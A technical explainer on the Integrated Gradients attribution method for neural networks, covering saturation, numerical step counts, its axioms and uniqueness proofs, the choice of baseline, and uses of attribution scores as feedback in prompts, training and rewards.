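# Integrated Gradients as a feedback signal: baselines, paths, faithfulness and whether attributions are reasons

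## What Integrated Gradients computes and how its scores are fed back

Integrated Gradients (IG) explains single outputs of a neural network. It takes one input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and gives each part a number for its share in the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to help people, such as developers looking for faults in a model or doctors deciding how far to trust one. Researchers now also feed these numbers back to models through prompts, training and rewards. Both uses assume that a high number marks something the model relied on, and how far that holds depends on how the numbers are computed.

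IG is an attribution method. It treats a network as a function $F$ that takes a list of numbers, such as pixel intensities, and returns one number, such as the probability that a photograph shows a fireboat. An attribution is a number for each input feature, which may be a pixel, a column of a table or a token (the word or word piece that a language model reads). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe attribution as distributing credit or blame for one prediction among the features.

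For a linear model, this only requires multiplying each feature by its coefficient. A deep network has no fixed coefficients, and the closest equivalent is the gradient, a list of slopes with one per feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. One backward pass through the network, the same computation used in training, gives all the slopes at once. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) traces gradient-based attribution to Simonyan and co-workers, who computed such gradients for photographs to find the regions behind a classification. The result is a saliency map, a heat map of attributions over the input.

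Assigning credit also requires a comparison. Blaming a burst pipe for a flooded kitchen, for example, means comparing the flooded kitchen with how it would be if the pipe were intact. Sundararajan and colleagues built this comparison into their definition of attribution by using a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the features, such as an all-black image for pictures or a vector of zeros for text. The scores depend on the choice of baseline.

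### Why the gradient alone fails

The 2017 paper illustrates this problem with a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. ReLU, a standard building block of networks, returns its argument when that is positive and 0 otherwise. So $f$ rises linearly from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, and stays at 1 after that. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 between them, and only $x$ can account for the rise. But the slope at $x = 2$ is 0, so an attribution that uses the gradient at the input gives $x$ a score of 0.

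This is called saturation, meaning that the output has flattened out by the time the features reach their actual values. Real networks also saturate. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of an image classifier, Inception V4, for a series of blends between a baseline image and a photograph. The output for the correct class rises sharply while the photograph is still faint in the blend, then hardly changes. A gradient taken at the unblended photograph therefore measures the slope where the output is nearly flat.

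The zero slope is correct, because moving $x$ from 2 to 2.01 doesn't change the output. But it doesn't show how the output got from 0 to 1.

### The formula and a worked example

IG takes gradients all along the way from the baseline to the input and averages them. For feature $i$ the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

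Here $x$ is the input and $x'$ the baseline. The expression $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ blends the two. It equals the baseline when $\alpha = 0$ and the input when $\alpha = 1$. With a black baseline, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the picture at half brightness. As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the blends trace a straight line, which is IG's path. The fraction is the slope of the output in feature $i$ at a given blend, and the integral averages that slope over the path. The factor in front is the difference between feature $i$'s input and baseline values, and multiplying by it converts the average slope into an amount of output. A feature whose input value equals its baseline value therefore scores 0, however steep the slope.

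In the one-variable example, the blends are the points $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance travelled, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

The scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. This follows from the chain rule: the rate at which $F$ changes along the path is the sum over features of slope times distance, and adding up those changes along the path gives the total change in the output.

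A computer cannot take the slope at infinitely many blends, so it takes $m$ of them, evenly spaced:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

With $m = 5$, the example has sample points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, where the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The slopes average 0.4, which gives a score of 0.8, but completeness requires 1. We can detect this error of 0.2 without knowing the true integral, because the required value depends only on the outputs at the two ends of the path.

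With $m = 1$, the only sample point is the input itself, so IG is the plain gradient times the distance from the baseline, and the score is 0. For odd $m$, the score is $(m-1)/m$, and the error first drops below 5% at 21 steps. Six steps do worse than five, with a score of 0.67, because one of the six points lands exactly on the kink at $x = 1$, where common software takes the slope to be 0.

### How many steps are enough

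Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, and advised developers to check completeness and add steps if the check failed. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system because that network was highly nonlinear.

Later work on language models suggests that no fixed number of steps is safe. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, measured the completeness gap for BERT and RoBERTa, which they used to classify texts. With the large version of BERT, the gap first fell below 5% within 100 steps for more than 60 of 100 news items, and within 1,000 steps for 98. These counts may overstate the method's accuracy, because the gap does not shrink steadily as steps are added. At a fixed 5,000 steps, some items still had a gap of more than 700%.

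Makino and colleagues attribute these errors to a gradient that is close to zero along most of the path and changes sharply in a few narrow stretches, which lie in different places for different texts. The sum misses any stretch that contains no sample point. One text had its largest error at 270 steps and its smallest at 870. The scores of some words also shifted a great deal while others barely changed, so a poor sum can change which words stand out. The researchers recommend increasing the number of steps for each text until the gap is small enough.

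Another remedy is to place the steps better. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate error bound to which each step contributes half the gradient's rate of change times the square of the step's width. Steps should therefore be narrow where the gradient changes fast, and the paper's algorithm chooses sample points that minimise the bound. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023) spaces the steps unevenly to reach a given tolerance with fewer of them.

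A large gap shows that something is wrong, but a small gap does not rule out errors in individual scores. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the numerical error of the path integral summed over all features, so errors in single features can cancel. For example, let $F = f(x_1) - f(x_2)$, where $f$ is the example function and both inputs are 2. The true scores are 1 and −1. Five steps give 0.8 and −0.8, and one step gives 0 and 0, but in both cases the scores add up to the correct total of zero.

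*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting Earth-system models, adds a check that does not depend on the total by correlating the scores from $m$ steps with those from $2m$. It recommends just 8 steps for such models when they are run locally on a graphics processor. *IG-Lens* (2026), which divides a model's output probability among its layers, credits each step with the observed change in output across it. Those changes add up exactly whatever the number of steps, so completeness can't show that too few were used.

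The number of steps used with language models varies by a factor of hundreds. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They settled on 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral and 1,000 for Qwen, which converged more slowly. *XU-RS* (2026) compares a prompt with 128 references, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five, for a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses only seven steps. Its main result, a difference in similarity between sets of attributions, was 0.06 with one step, 0.10 with two or three, 0.31 with four and 0.26 with seven. This is decent evidence that the average result no longer depends on the step count, but weaker evidence about any single score.

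The right number of steps depends partly on the task. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) uses IG to find words that an attacker has swapped to fool a RoBERTa classifier. Going from 10 to 100 steps raised the time per text from 0.043 to 0.296 seconds. The ranking of suspicious words stopped improving at about 25 steps, but the detector's F1 score kept rising, from 0.803 at 10 steps to 0.839 at 100.

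### From vectors to one score per token

A language model represents each token as an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and IG scores every one of those numbers separately. Nobody wants to read that. The usual step is to add them up, as Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, do:

$$\mathrm{IG}(\text{token}) = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = (e - e') \cdot \bar{g},$$

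where $e$ is the token's embedding, $e'$ the baseline embedding and $\bar{g}$ the gradient averaged along the path. Summing preserves completeness, so the token scores still add up to the change in the output. Taking the mean over the vector shrinks every score by the same factor and leaves the ranking alone. Taking the L2 norm (square the numbers, add them, take the root) discards the signs and breaks completeness.

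This choice can matter a great deal. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared a multilingual model's attributions for the words of an English sentence with those for the aligned words of its translation. For IG, the average rank correlation was 0.19 with the mean and 0.61 with the L2 norm. The higher correlation does not show that the L2 norm is better, because a norm measures only size, and sizes could agree across languages even if directions do not.

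Displays also differ in how they show a score's sign, which is positive if the feature raised the output relative to the baseline and negative if it lowered it. Sundararajan and colleagues coloured words red for positive, blue for negative and grey for zero. But in their retinal images, green is positive and red is negative, so red has opposite meanings in two figures of the same paper. Other displays drop the sign, so a bright pixel may have counted against the predicted class. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, for example, sums the scores of a pixel's colour channels, takes the absolute value and caps it at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels do not dominate the map.

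The same issue arises when scores are averaged over many texts. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), on detecting dementia, computes both the signed mean and the mean absolute value of each word's scores. The signed mean shows whether the word tends to support or oppose the diagnosis, and the mean absolute value shows how large its contribution is in either direction. A word that adds 0.3 in half the texts and subtracts 0.3 in the other half has a signed mean of zero and a mean absolute value of 0.3. Wang and colleagues prefer absolute values because, in reasoning text, a token with a negative score may belong to a failed attempt that the model needed to reach the right answer.

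### Where the scores go

An attribution becomes a feedback signal when someone uses it to change something. In all five applications in the 2017 paper, a person received the attributions. For an object recogniser, the IG maps highlighted distinctive features of the image better than the gradient did. In a translation system, "morning" received most of the attribution for the German word "morgen". For a question classifier, the attributions revealed a usable new rule, that "total number" signals a numeric answer, and showed that the classifier wrongly treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a network that screens molecules for drug activity, atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, and Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to a flaw in the architecture. This last example is the most convincing of the five because anyone can confirm the flaw without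 looking at an attribution.

The remaining application, a model that grades diabetic eye disease, provides weaker evidence. The scores fell on lesions that a human could see, which shows that the map agrees with human expectations. That makes the map plausible, meaning convincing to people, but doesn't establish that it is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model computed. Zaman and Belinkov found that the attribution methods that did best on plausibility were not the ones that did best on faithfulness.

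IG scores can also be fed back to parts of a machine-learning system. Wang and Atanasova use them in a prompt, giving a model the five input words that scored highest for its answer and asking it to revise its explanation accordingly. Wang and colleagues use them in a training loss, the quantity that training drives down. They use IG to pick the segments of a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) that the model should learn from, and mask the rest. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, use attributions to set rewards. They start with the score that a reward model gives to a reasoning step and adjust it for each token according to the size of that token's attribution. *Grad2Reward* (2026) does much the same with the verdict of a judge model.

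To save computation, both of these reward methods take the gradient only at the finished text instead of computing IG in full. This is equivalent to using the sum with $m = 1$, which gave the example function a score of 0.

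## What the axioms guarantee

When a saliency map looks wrong, the fault may lie with the model or with the method. If the map for a photograph of a bird highlights the sky, the model may rely on the sky, or the scores may be misplaced. Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an experiment that would tell these apart and found none. If altering the highlighted pixels lowers the output, the cause may only be that the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Measuring how much of the score falls inside a human-drawn box around the object doesn't settle the question either, because the background can also be evidence. In their photograph of a cabbage butterfly, IG highlighted the leaf as well.

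So they turned to axioms, properties that an attribution method should have whatever model it explains. Their paper uses six.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and their outputs differ, that feature's score is not zero. | For $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, baseline 0 and input 2, the score of $x$ must not be 0. |
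| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | If the function does not depend on a feature, that feature's score is zero. | In $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2$, $x_2$ scores 0. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with equal outputs for all inputs have equal scores. | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ are the same function, so $x$ scores the same in both. |
| Linearity | The scores for $aF + bG$ are $a$ times the scores for $F$ plus $b$ times the scores for $G$. | If a model averages two others, its scores are the averages of theirs. |
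| Completeness | The scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. | If the output rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the scores sum to 0.8. |
| Symmetry preservation | If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, their scores are equal. | In $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x_1 + x_2)$, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), both features score the same. |

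IG has all six properties if the network meets some smoothness conditions. Among rival methods, the plain gradient fails sensitivity (a), as do two older ways of making saliency maps, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation fail implementation invariance. Both work backwards through the network using finite differences, where the change in a unit's output between baseline and input is divided by the change in the unit's own input.

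The 2017 paper demonstrates the failure with two networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

Both networks output 0 when $x_1$ is below 1 and have the same formula above that, so they compute the same function. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (3, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. IG gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, while DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$ but 2 and −1 for $g$. DeepLIFT's attributions differ because the input to the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 in $f$ and from 0 to 1 in $g$, so the finite-difference slope across that ReLU is 1/2 in $f$ and 1 in $g$.

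### The argument for the straight line

The strongest theoretical support for IG was a claim of uniqueness that came from the economics of cost sharing, the problem of dividing a joint bill among the people who ran it up. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) treats attribution as a cost-sharing problem. In one of its examples, a firm buys goods abroad, and its spending is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86. Multiplying each change by the slope at the final values gives 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate. These add up to 130.5, which is 44.5 more than the actual rise.

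The game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a better rule in 1974. It moves all the quantities together at constant rates from their old values to their new ones, and multiplies each quantity's change by the average slope of the result with respect to that quantity along the way. Here that gives about 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, which sum to 86. This is the IG formula with the old values as the baseline.

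The uniqueness argument starts from a wider family, the path methods. Let $\gamma(t)$ be any path that starts at the baseline when $t = 0$ and reaches the input when $t = 1$. The score of feature $i$ is then

$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}\,dt,$$

the slope at each point times the speed at which the feature is moving there. IG is the case where $\gamma$ is a straight line. Every path method satisfies dummy, linearity, completeness and implementation invariance.

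Sundararajan and colleagues also concluded the converse, that only path methods satisfy the four axioms, by applying a cost-sharing theorem to neural networks. The theorem, from Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004), represents additive cost-sharing methods that satisfy dummy as weighted averages of path methods, possibly over infinitely many paths.

Symmetry is then needed to narrow the choice to one path. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) illustrates this with $F = x_1x_2$, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The score of $x_1$ is the area under the path in the unit square, and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it. A straight line gives each a half. The curve $x_2 = x_1^2$ gives them 1/3 and 2/3, although the two features play the same role. An S-shaped curve could still divide the square evenly, so this example doesn't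 rule out every bent path. The proof therefore constructs a function for each one. That function varies only over a stretch where one feature is ahead of the other, and the lagging feature gets the larger score.

Even in 2017, the claim was limited to single paths. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that averages over several paths can also satisfy every axiom. Shapley values are one example, computed by changing the features one at a time and averaging over all orders.

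### Errors in the argument and their repair

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, found that the second step fails. Friedman's theorem applies to smooth cost functions that never fall as demand grows, and to cost shares that are never negative. A neural network's output can fall as a feature grows, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative, and this admits methods that the theorem excludes.

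Their counterexample is again $F = x_1x_2$, now with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and back down to (1, 0). On the first leg, $x_1$ is 0, so raising $x_2$ has no effect. On the second, $x_1$ rises to 1 and gets a score of 1. On the third, $x_2$ falls back to 0 and gets a score of −1. The scores (1, −1) sum to the correct total of 0, and the method satisfies all four axioms, but no average of paths without detours could produce a negative score here.

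The detour also undermines the claim that completeness implies sensitivity (a). Take $F = x_1x_2 - x_1$ with the same path. The output falls from 0 to −1 and only $x_1$ differs from its baseline value, but $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ scores −1. The implication still holds for IG, because a feature that equals its baseline value always scores 0.

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding an axiom they call non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. With this addition, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone paths, along which no feature reverses direction. The proof adds a linear function to $F$ that is steep enough to keep the sum from falling, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and uses linearity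 to subtract the linear function's scores. The result extends to networks with ReLUs if the paths do not run along kinks. Whether the original four axioms admit anything other than averages of paths remained an open question. In 2011, Sun and Sundararajan had used a very similar positivity axiom but only suspected that the cost-sharing theorems would carry over.

The symmetry step also had a gap, because the axiom applies only when two features share both their baseline value and their input value. Lerma and Lucas built a path that is straight in those cases and curved in others, and it satisfies the axiom as worded. They call the example artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line because of it.

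They also corrected the conditions for completeness. The 2017 paper required the function to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so IG would give the input a score of 0 instead of 1. Ordinary networks avoid this problem because their slopes are bounded, but they must also be differentiable almost everywhere along the path. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the whole path lies on the kink, where the gradient does not exist, so IG is undefined.

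Software still returns scores, but they depend on how the code computes the maximum. If it uses $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ and takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0, $x_2$ gets all the credit, whereas $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$ gives it all to $x_1$. The computed scores therefore violate both symmetry and implementation invariance in this case. An exact tie along an entire path should be rare in practice.

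Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then proved four versions of the uniqueness claim.

| Version | Assumptions that single out IG |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | The method uses a single monotone path; symmetry preservation; affine scale invariance |
| Proportionality | Linearity; completeness; non-decreasing positivity; affine scale invariance; proportionality |
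| Monotonicity | Linearity; completeness; dummy; symmetric monotonicity; for networks with ReLUs, also non-decreasing positivity |
| Monomials | A fixed rule for products of powers; continuity under Taylor approximation |

Affine scale invariance means that changing a feature's units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, does not change its score if the model is adjusted to match. This closes the gap in the symmetry step by forcing the path to have the same shape for all inputs and baselines.

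Proportionality requires the scores to be proportional to the feature values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For example, IG gives scores of 180 and 36 for the cube of $x_1 + x_2$ at (5, 1). *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) had already based a uniqueness claim on this property, but its argument had the same flaw as the 2017 one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the property looks more sensible for investors sharing a return than for features of a model.

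Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one function's slope in one feature is nowhere greater than another function's slope in another feature, the first feature's score per unit of change is not greater either. The monomial version divides a product's value among its features in proportion to their exponents, so with a zero baseline $x_1^2x_2$ gives two thirds of its value to $x_1$. It also requires that as polynomial approximations get closer to a function, their scores approach the function's score. The proof covers smooth functions, and IG's scores for a ReLU network are the limit of its scores for smoothed copies of the network, provided the path avoids the kinks.

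These theorems are sound, but each is only as convincing as its least obvious assumption. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best attribution method, because in cost-sharing theory no single rule has every desirable property.

Researchers continue to propose other paths with similar guarantees. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that symmetry is the only axiom that might fail when the straight line is replaced. *IG2* (2024) uses a curved path and proves symmetry, but it takes gradients of a hidden representation, so its implementation invariance covers only the layers before that representation. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) satisfies all but one of the standard axioms, some of them only under extra conditions on the user-supplied causal structure.

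### What each axiom is worth to a reader

Completeness requires only that the scores sum to the change in $F$ from the baseline to the input, and IG satisfies it for every baseline. For $F = x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), IG gives scores of 0.5 and 0.5 from the baseline (0, 0), 0 and 1 from (1, 0), and 1 and 0 from (0, 1). Each pair sums to 1, the change in $F$. A method that assigned the entire change to the first feature would also satisfy completeness.

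The fixed total gives the scores a scale. In the 2017 paper's molecule example, pairs of bonded atoms contribute 46% of the predicted activity and all other pairs −3%. Such percentages make sense only if the scores have a known sum and the output at the baseline is close to zero. But it is debatable whether contributions should have a fixed sum. For $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), setting either feature to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0, so the two effects add up to 2. Completeness requires the scores to add up to 1, and the score of 0.5 that each feature receives does not match the effect of removing either feature or both.

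Sensitivity (a) guarantees little for most real inputs because it applies only when the input differs from the baseline in a single feature, and a photograph differs from a black image in nearly every pixel. Symmetry also rarely applies. It covers only features that can be swapped without ever changing the output, and swapping two pixels or two words will change a trained network's output for at least some inputs.

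Dummy is the most useful of the six axioms for an audit. If a model ignores a feature, its slope is zero everywhere, so IG gives it exactly zero with any number of steps. A nonzero score therefore proves that the function depends on the feature somewhere. Sundararajan and Najmi show that not every attribution method guarantees this. One variant of Shapley values, applied to a linear model of diabetes progression, gave nonzero scores to the seven of ten features that the model did not use. A zero IG score doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature, because the feature may equal its baseline value or positive and negative slopes may have cancelled.

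*Explaining Explanations* (2020) defends implementation invariance by arguing that scores should reflect a model's decision surface and not incidental details of its structure. Training can reach different weights that compute the same function. But implementation invariance also means that IG cannot show how a network computes its function. If one network had memorised a table of answers and another had learned a rule, and their outputs agreed on all inputs, their IG scores would be identical. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that they had not addressed the network's logic or the interactions between features.

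The axioms don't determine what counts as a feature, and that choice can reverse the sign of a score. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser whose price per click doubles both for search advertisements, from $1 to $2, and for advertisements on other websites, from 1 cent to 2 cents. Clicks on the cheaper advertisements also grow from 100 to 10,000, so the average price per click falls from about 50 cents to 4 cents. Attributions that satisfy the axioms show price raising spending if the two prices are separate features, but lowering it if the average price is the feature.

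### Attribution between layers

Researchers also use IG inside networks to measure how strongly a feature in one layer influences a feature in a later one. The argument for a straight path is stronger here than for pixels, because no set of coordinate axes is obviously the right one for describing a hidden layer's activation vector. We can therefore choose axes so that the first points from the baseline to the activation vector. The activation vector then differs from the baseline only along that axis, so the other axes should get no credit. A straight path gives them none because it stays on the first axis, while a bent path leaves that axis and, for some functions, gives the others credit.

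Combined with Friedman's theorem, this requirement singles out IG without assuming symmetry. The argument still requires positivity because it assumes monotone paths, whose unwanted credits cannot cancel one another.

By the same argument, the answer for a single input is trivial, since the only direction that mattered is the one in which the activation pointed. Finding features that a network reuses requires combining scores over many inputs. Taking the root mean square stops positive and negative scores from cancelling, but the result no longer satisfies completeness.

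The choice of baseline is also unresolved. The average activation over a dataset is a natural candidate, but a layer does not generally map its average input to its average output. If a ReLU receives −1 for half the inputs and 1 for the rest, its average input is 0 and its average output is 0.5, but it maps 0 to 0. Scores computed into the ReLU would then account for changes in its output from 0, while scores computed out of it would use a baseline of 0.5 for that same output.

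## The baseline and what counts as an absent feature

A simple example is a model that takes the brightness of two pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and outputs the difference, $f = a - b$. If the first pixel is white ($a = 1$) and the second is black ($b = 0$), the output is 1. IG gives the pixels scores of (1, 0) from a black baseline, (0, 1) from a white one and (0.5, 0.5) from a grey one.

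The scores differ only because each pixel's distance from baseline to input depends on the baseline. From black, only the first pixel has to change to reach the input. From white, only the second does, and from grey, each changes by half. Saturation and numerical error can't explain the disagreement, because the slopes are 1 and −1 everywhere.

The usual checks don't favour any of the three baselines. Each pair of scores sums to 1, so all three maps are complete. Sundararajan and colleagues also advise choosing a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the scores add up to the output itself. Here the output is exactly 0 for black, white and grey. They acknowledge that this rule isn't sufficient. A tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can give it a score of zero for "elephant", and a map that used the altered photograph as its baseline could contain artefacts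 from it.

### Features that match the baseline

IG with a black baseline never highlights black pixels, even when they make up the object, because they match the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, shows this with a photograph of a killer whale, whose black parts stay dark in the attribution map. A baseline of any other colour has the same effect on pixels of that colour. In one sense this is intended, because an absent feature should get no credit. It becomes a problem when the value chosen to represent absence also carries information that the model uses.

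In their medical example, a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is 0. With a baseline of zeros, blood sugar gets a score of 0, even though a reading of 0 would be fatal and is the reason for the alarm. Categorical features cause a similar problem. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) point out that if a column codes four categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3, then 0 is one of the categories.

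The meaning of zero also depends on how the data are coded. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, which made black −1 and white 0, and built a second network whose first-layer bias compensates for the shift. If the original first layer has weights $w$ and bias $b$, and the shift is $m$, the new bias is $b - w^\top m$. This cancels the $w^\top m$ that the shift adds, so the two networks have the same outputs and gradients for corresponding images.

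IG with a baseline of zeros nevertheless gave the two networks different maps. An image of zeros is black in the original coding and white in the shifted coding, so this repeats the switch from (1, 0) to (0, 1) on real digits. A baseline set to the lowest pixel value in the dataset gave identical maps, because it was black in both codings. But when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to every image and again adjusted the biases, the checkerboard showed up in the maps made with this baseline, although the pattern had no effect on the output.

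Shifting the baseline with the input solves the problem in all these cases, because the distances and gradients stay the same. The experiment is therefore a stronger objection to always using a vector of zeros as the baseline than to IG. For example, in a pipeline that subtracts the average colour from each image, a vector of zeros represents the average colour, not black.

### What each baseline assumes

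Researchers have proposed many replacements for the black image. The table shows the scores that the main ones produce on the two-pixel model, averaged over many draws when the baseline is random.

| Baseline | What stands for an absent pixel | Scores for $f = a - b$ | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | One fixed value | (1, 0) for black, (0, 1) for white | Blind to that colour |
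| Blurred input | An average of the pixel and its neighbours | (0.5, 0.5) if the blur evens out the two pixels | Low scores for smooth areas |
| Maximum distance | The allowed value farthest from the pixel's own | (1, 1) | Contains a lot of information about the input |
| Uniform noise | Any allowed value, all equally likely | (0.5, 0.5) | A single draw may land close to the input value |
| Gaussian noise around the input | A value near the pixel's own | (0, 0) if values may leave the allowed range | Close to the input when the noise is weak |
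| Training mean | The average value in the data | $(1 - \bar a, \bar b)$, where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the means | Blind to average values |
| Training samples | The value in another real example | $(1 - \bar a, \bar b)$ | Needs many samples |

The maximum distance baseline solves the blindness problem, since no pixel can equal its own baseline value. But here that baseline is (0, 1), the negative of the input, with an output of −1. The scores sum to 2 because they account for the change in output from a dark-bright pair to a bright-dark pair. That comparison is legitimate, but it starts from an image with the opposite contrast rather than one with the information removed.

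Gaussian noise has the opposite problem. It raises a pixel as often as it lowers it, so in a linear model the positive and negative scores cancel. Sturmfels and colleagues keep the noisy values within the allowed range, so noise can move a fully black or white pixel in only one direction, and its scores don't fully cancel.

Using a blurred copy of a photograph as the baseline removes detail but keeps the colours roughly in place. A pixel in the middle of a plain blue sky has almost the same value in both images, so it will score close to 0 even if the model relies heavily on blue.

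### Averaging over baselines

If every single baseline has a blind spot, a natural response is to use many and average the scores. Let $D$ be a distribution of baselines with density $p$. The averaged score is

$$\phi_i(x) = \int \mathrm{IG}_i(x; x')\, p(x')\, dx' .$$

Since IG is already an average over $\alpha$, we can write both averages as one:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

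This is expected gradients, a method from Erion and co-workers. To estimate it, we draw a baseline and a value of $\alpha$ at random, take the gradient at that blend of input and baseline, and multiply it by the input minus the baseline. We then average over many draws, without following the whole path from each baseline. The scores sum to $F(x) - \mathbb{E}[F(x')]$, the output minus the average output over the baselines. If the baselines are training examples, the scores explain why this prediction differs from the model's average prediction.

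Averaging over baselines removes most of the blindness, because a black pixel gets credit from every baseline in which it isn't black. If the baseline in the two-pixel model is black half the time and white half the time, the scores (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (0.5, 0.5).

For a linear model, using the mean of the baselines as a single baseline gives the same result as expected gradients, but for other models the results can differ sharply. Suppose a patient's risk is $s^2$, where $s$ is how far blood sugar lies above or below normal. Half the patients in the data have $s = -1$ and half have $s = 1$, so the mean is 0. A new patient with a normal reading, $s = 0$, matches the mean, so blood sugar gets an attribution of 0 against that baseline. Expected gradients gives −1, because the other patients all have a risk of 1 and this one has a risk of 0. The attribution of −1 is more useful to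 a doctor who wants to know why the model rates this patient as safe.

But someone still has to choose the distribution, and Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether they have only postponed the problem. Comparing a diabetic with the general population will tend to highlight different features than comparing the same person with other diabetics. The paper argues for using the training data because supervised learning already assumes that all inputs come from one distribution, so the same distribution can represent a pixel whose value we don't know.

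That argument is reasonable for a single pixel, but expected gradients replaces the whole image at once. The baseline is then another photograph with its own object in it, and the blends along the path are double exposures that do not occur in the training data. The method also needs more gradients than IG to converge, because it samples both the path and the baseline distribution.

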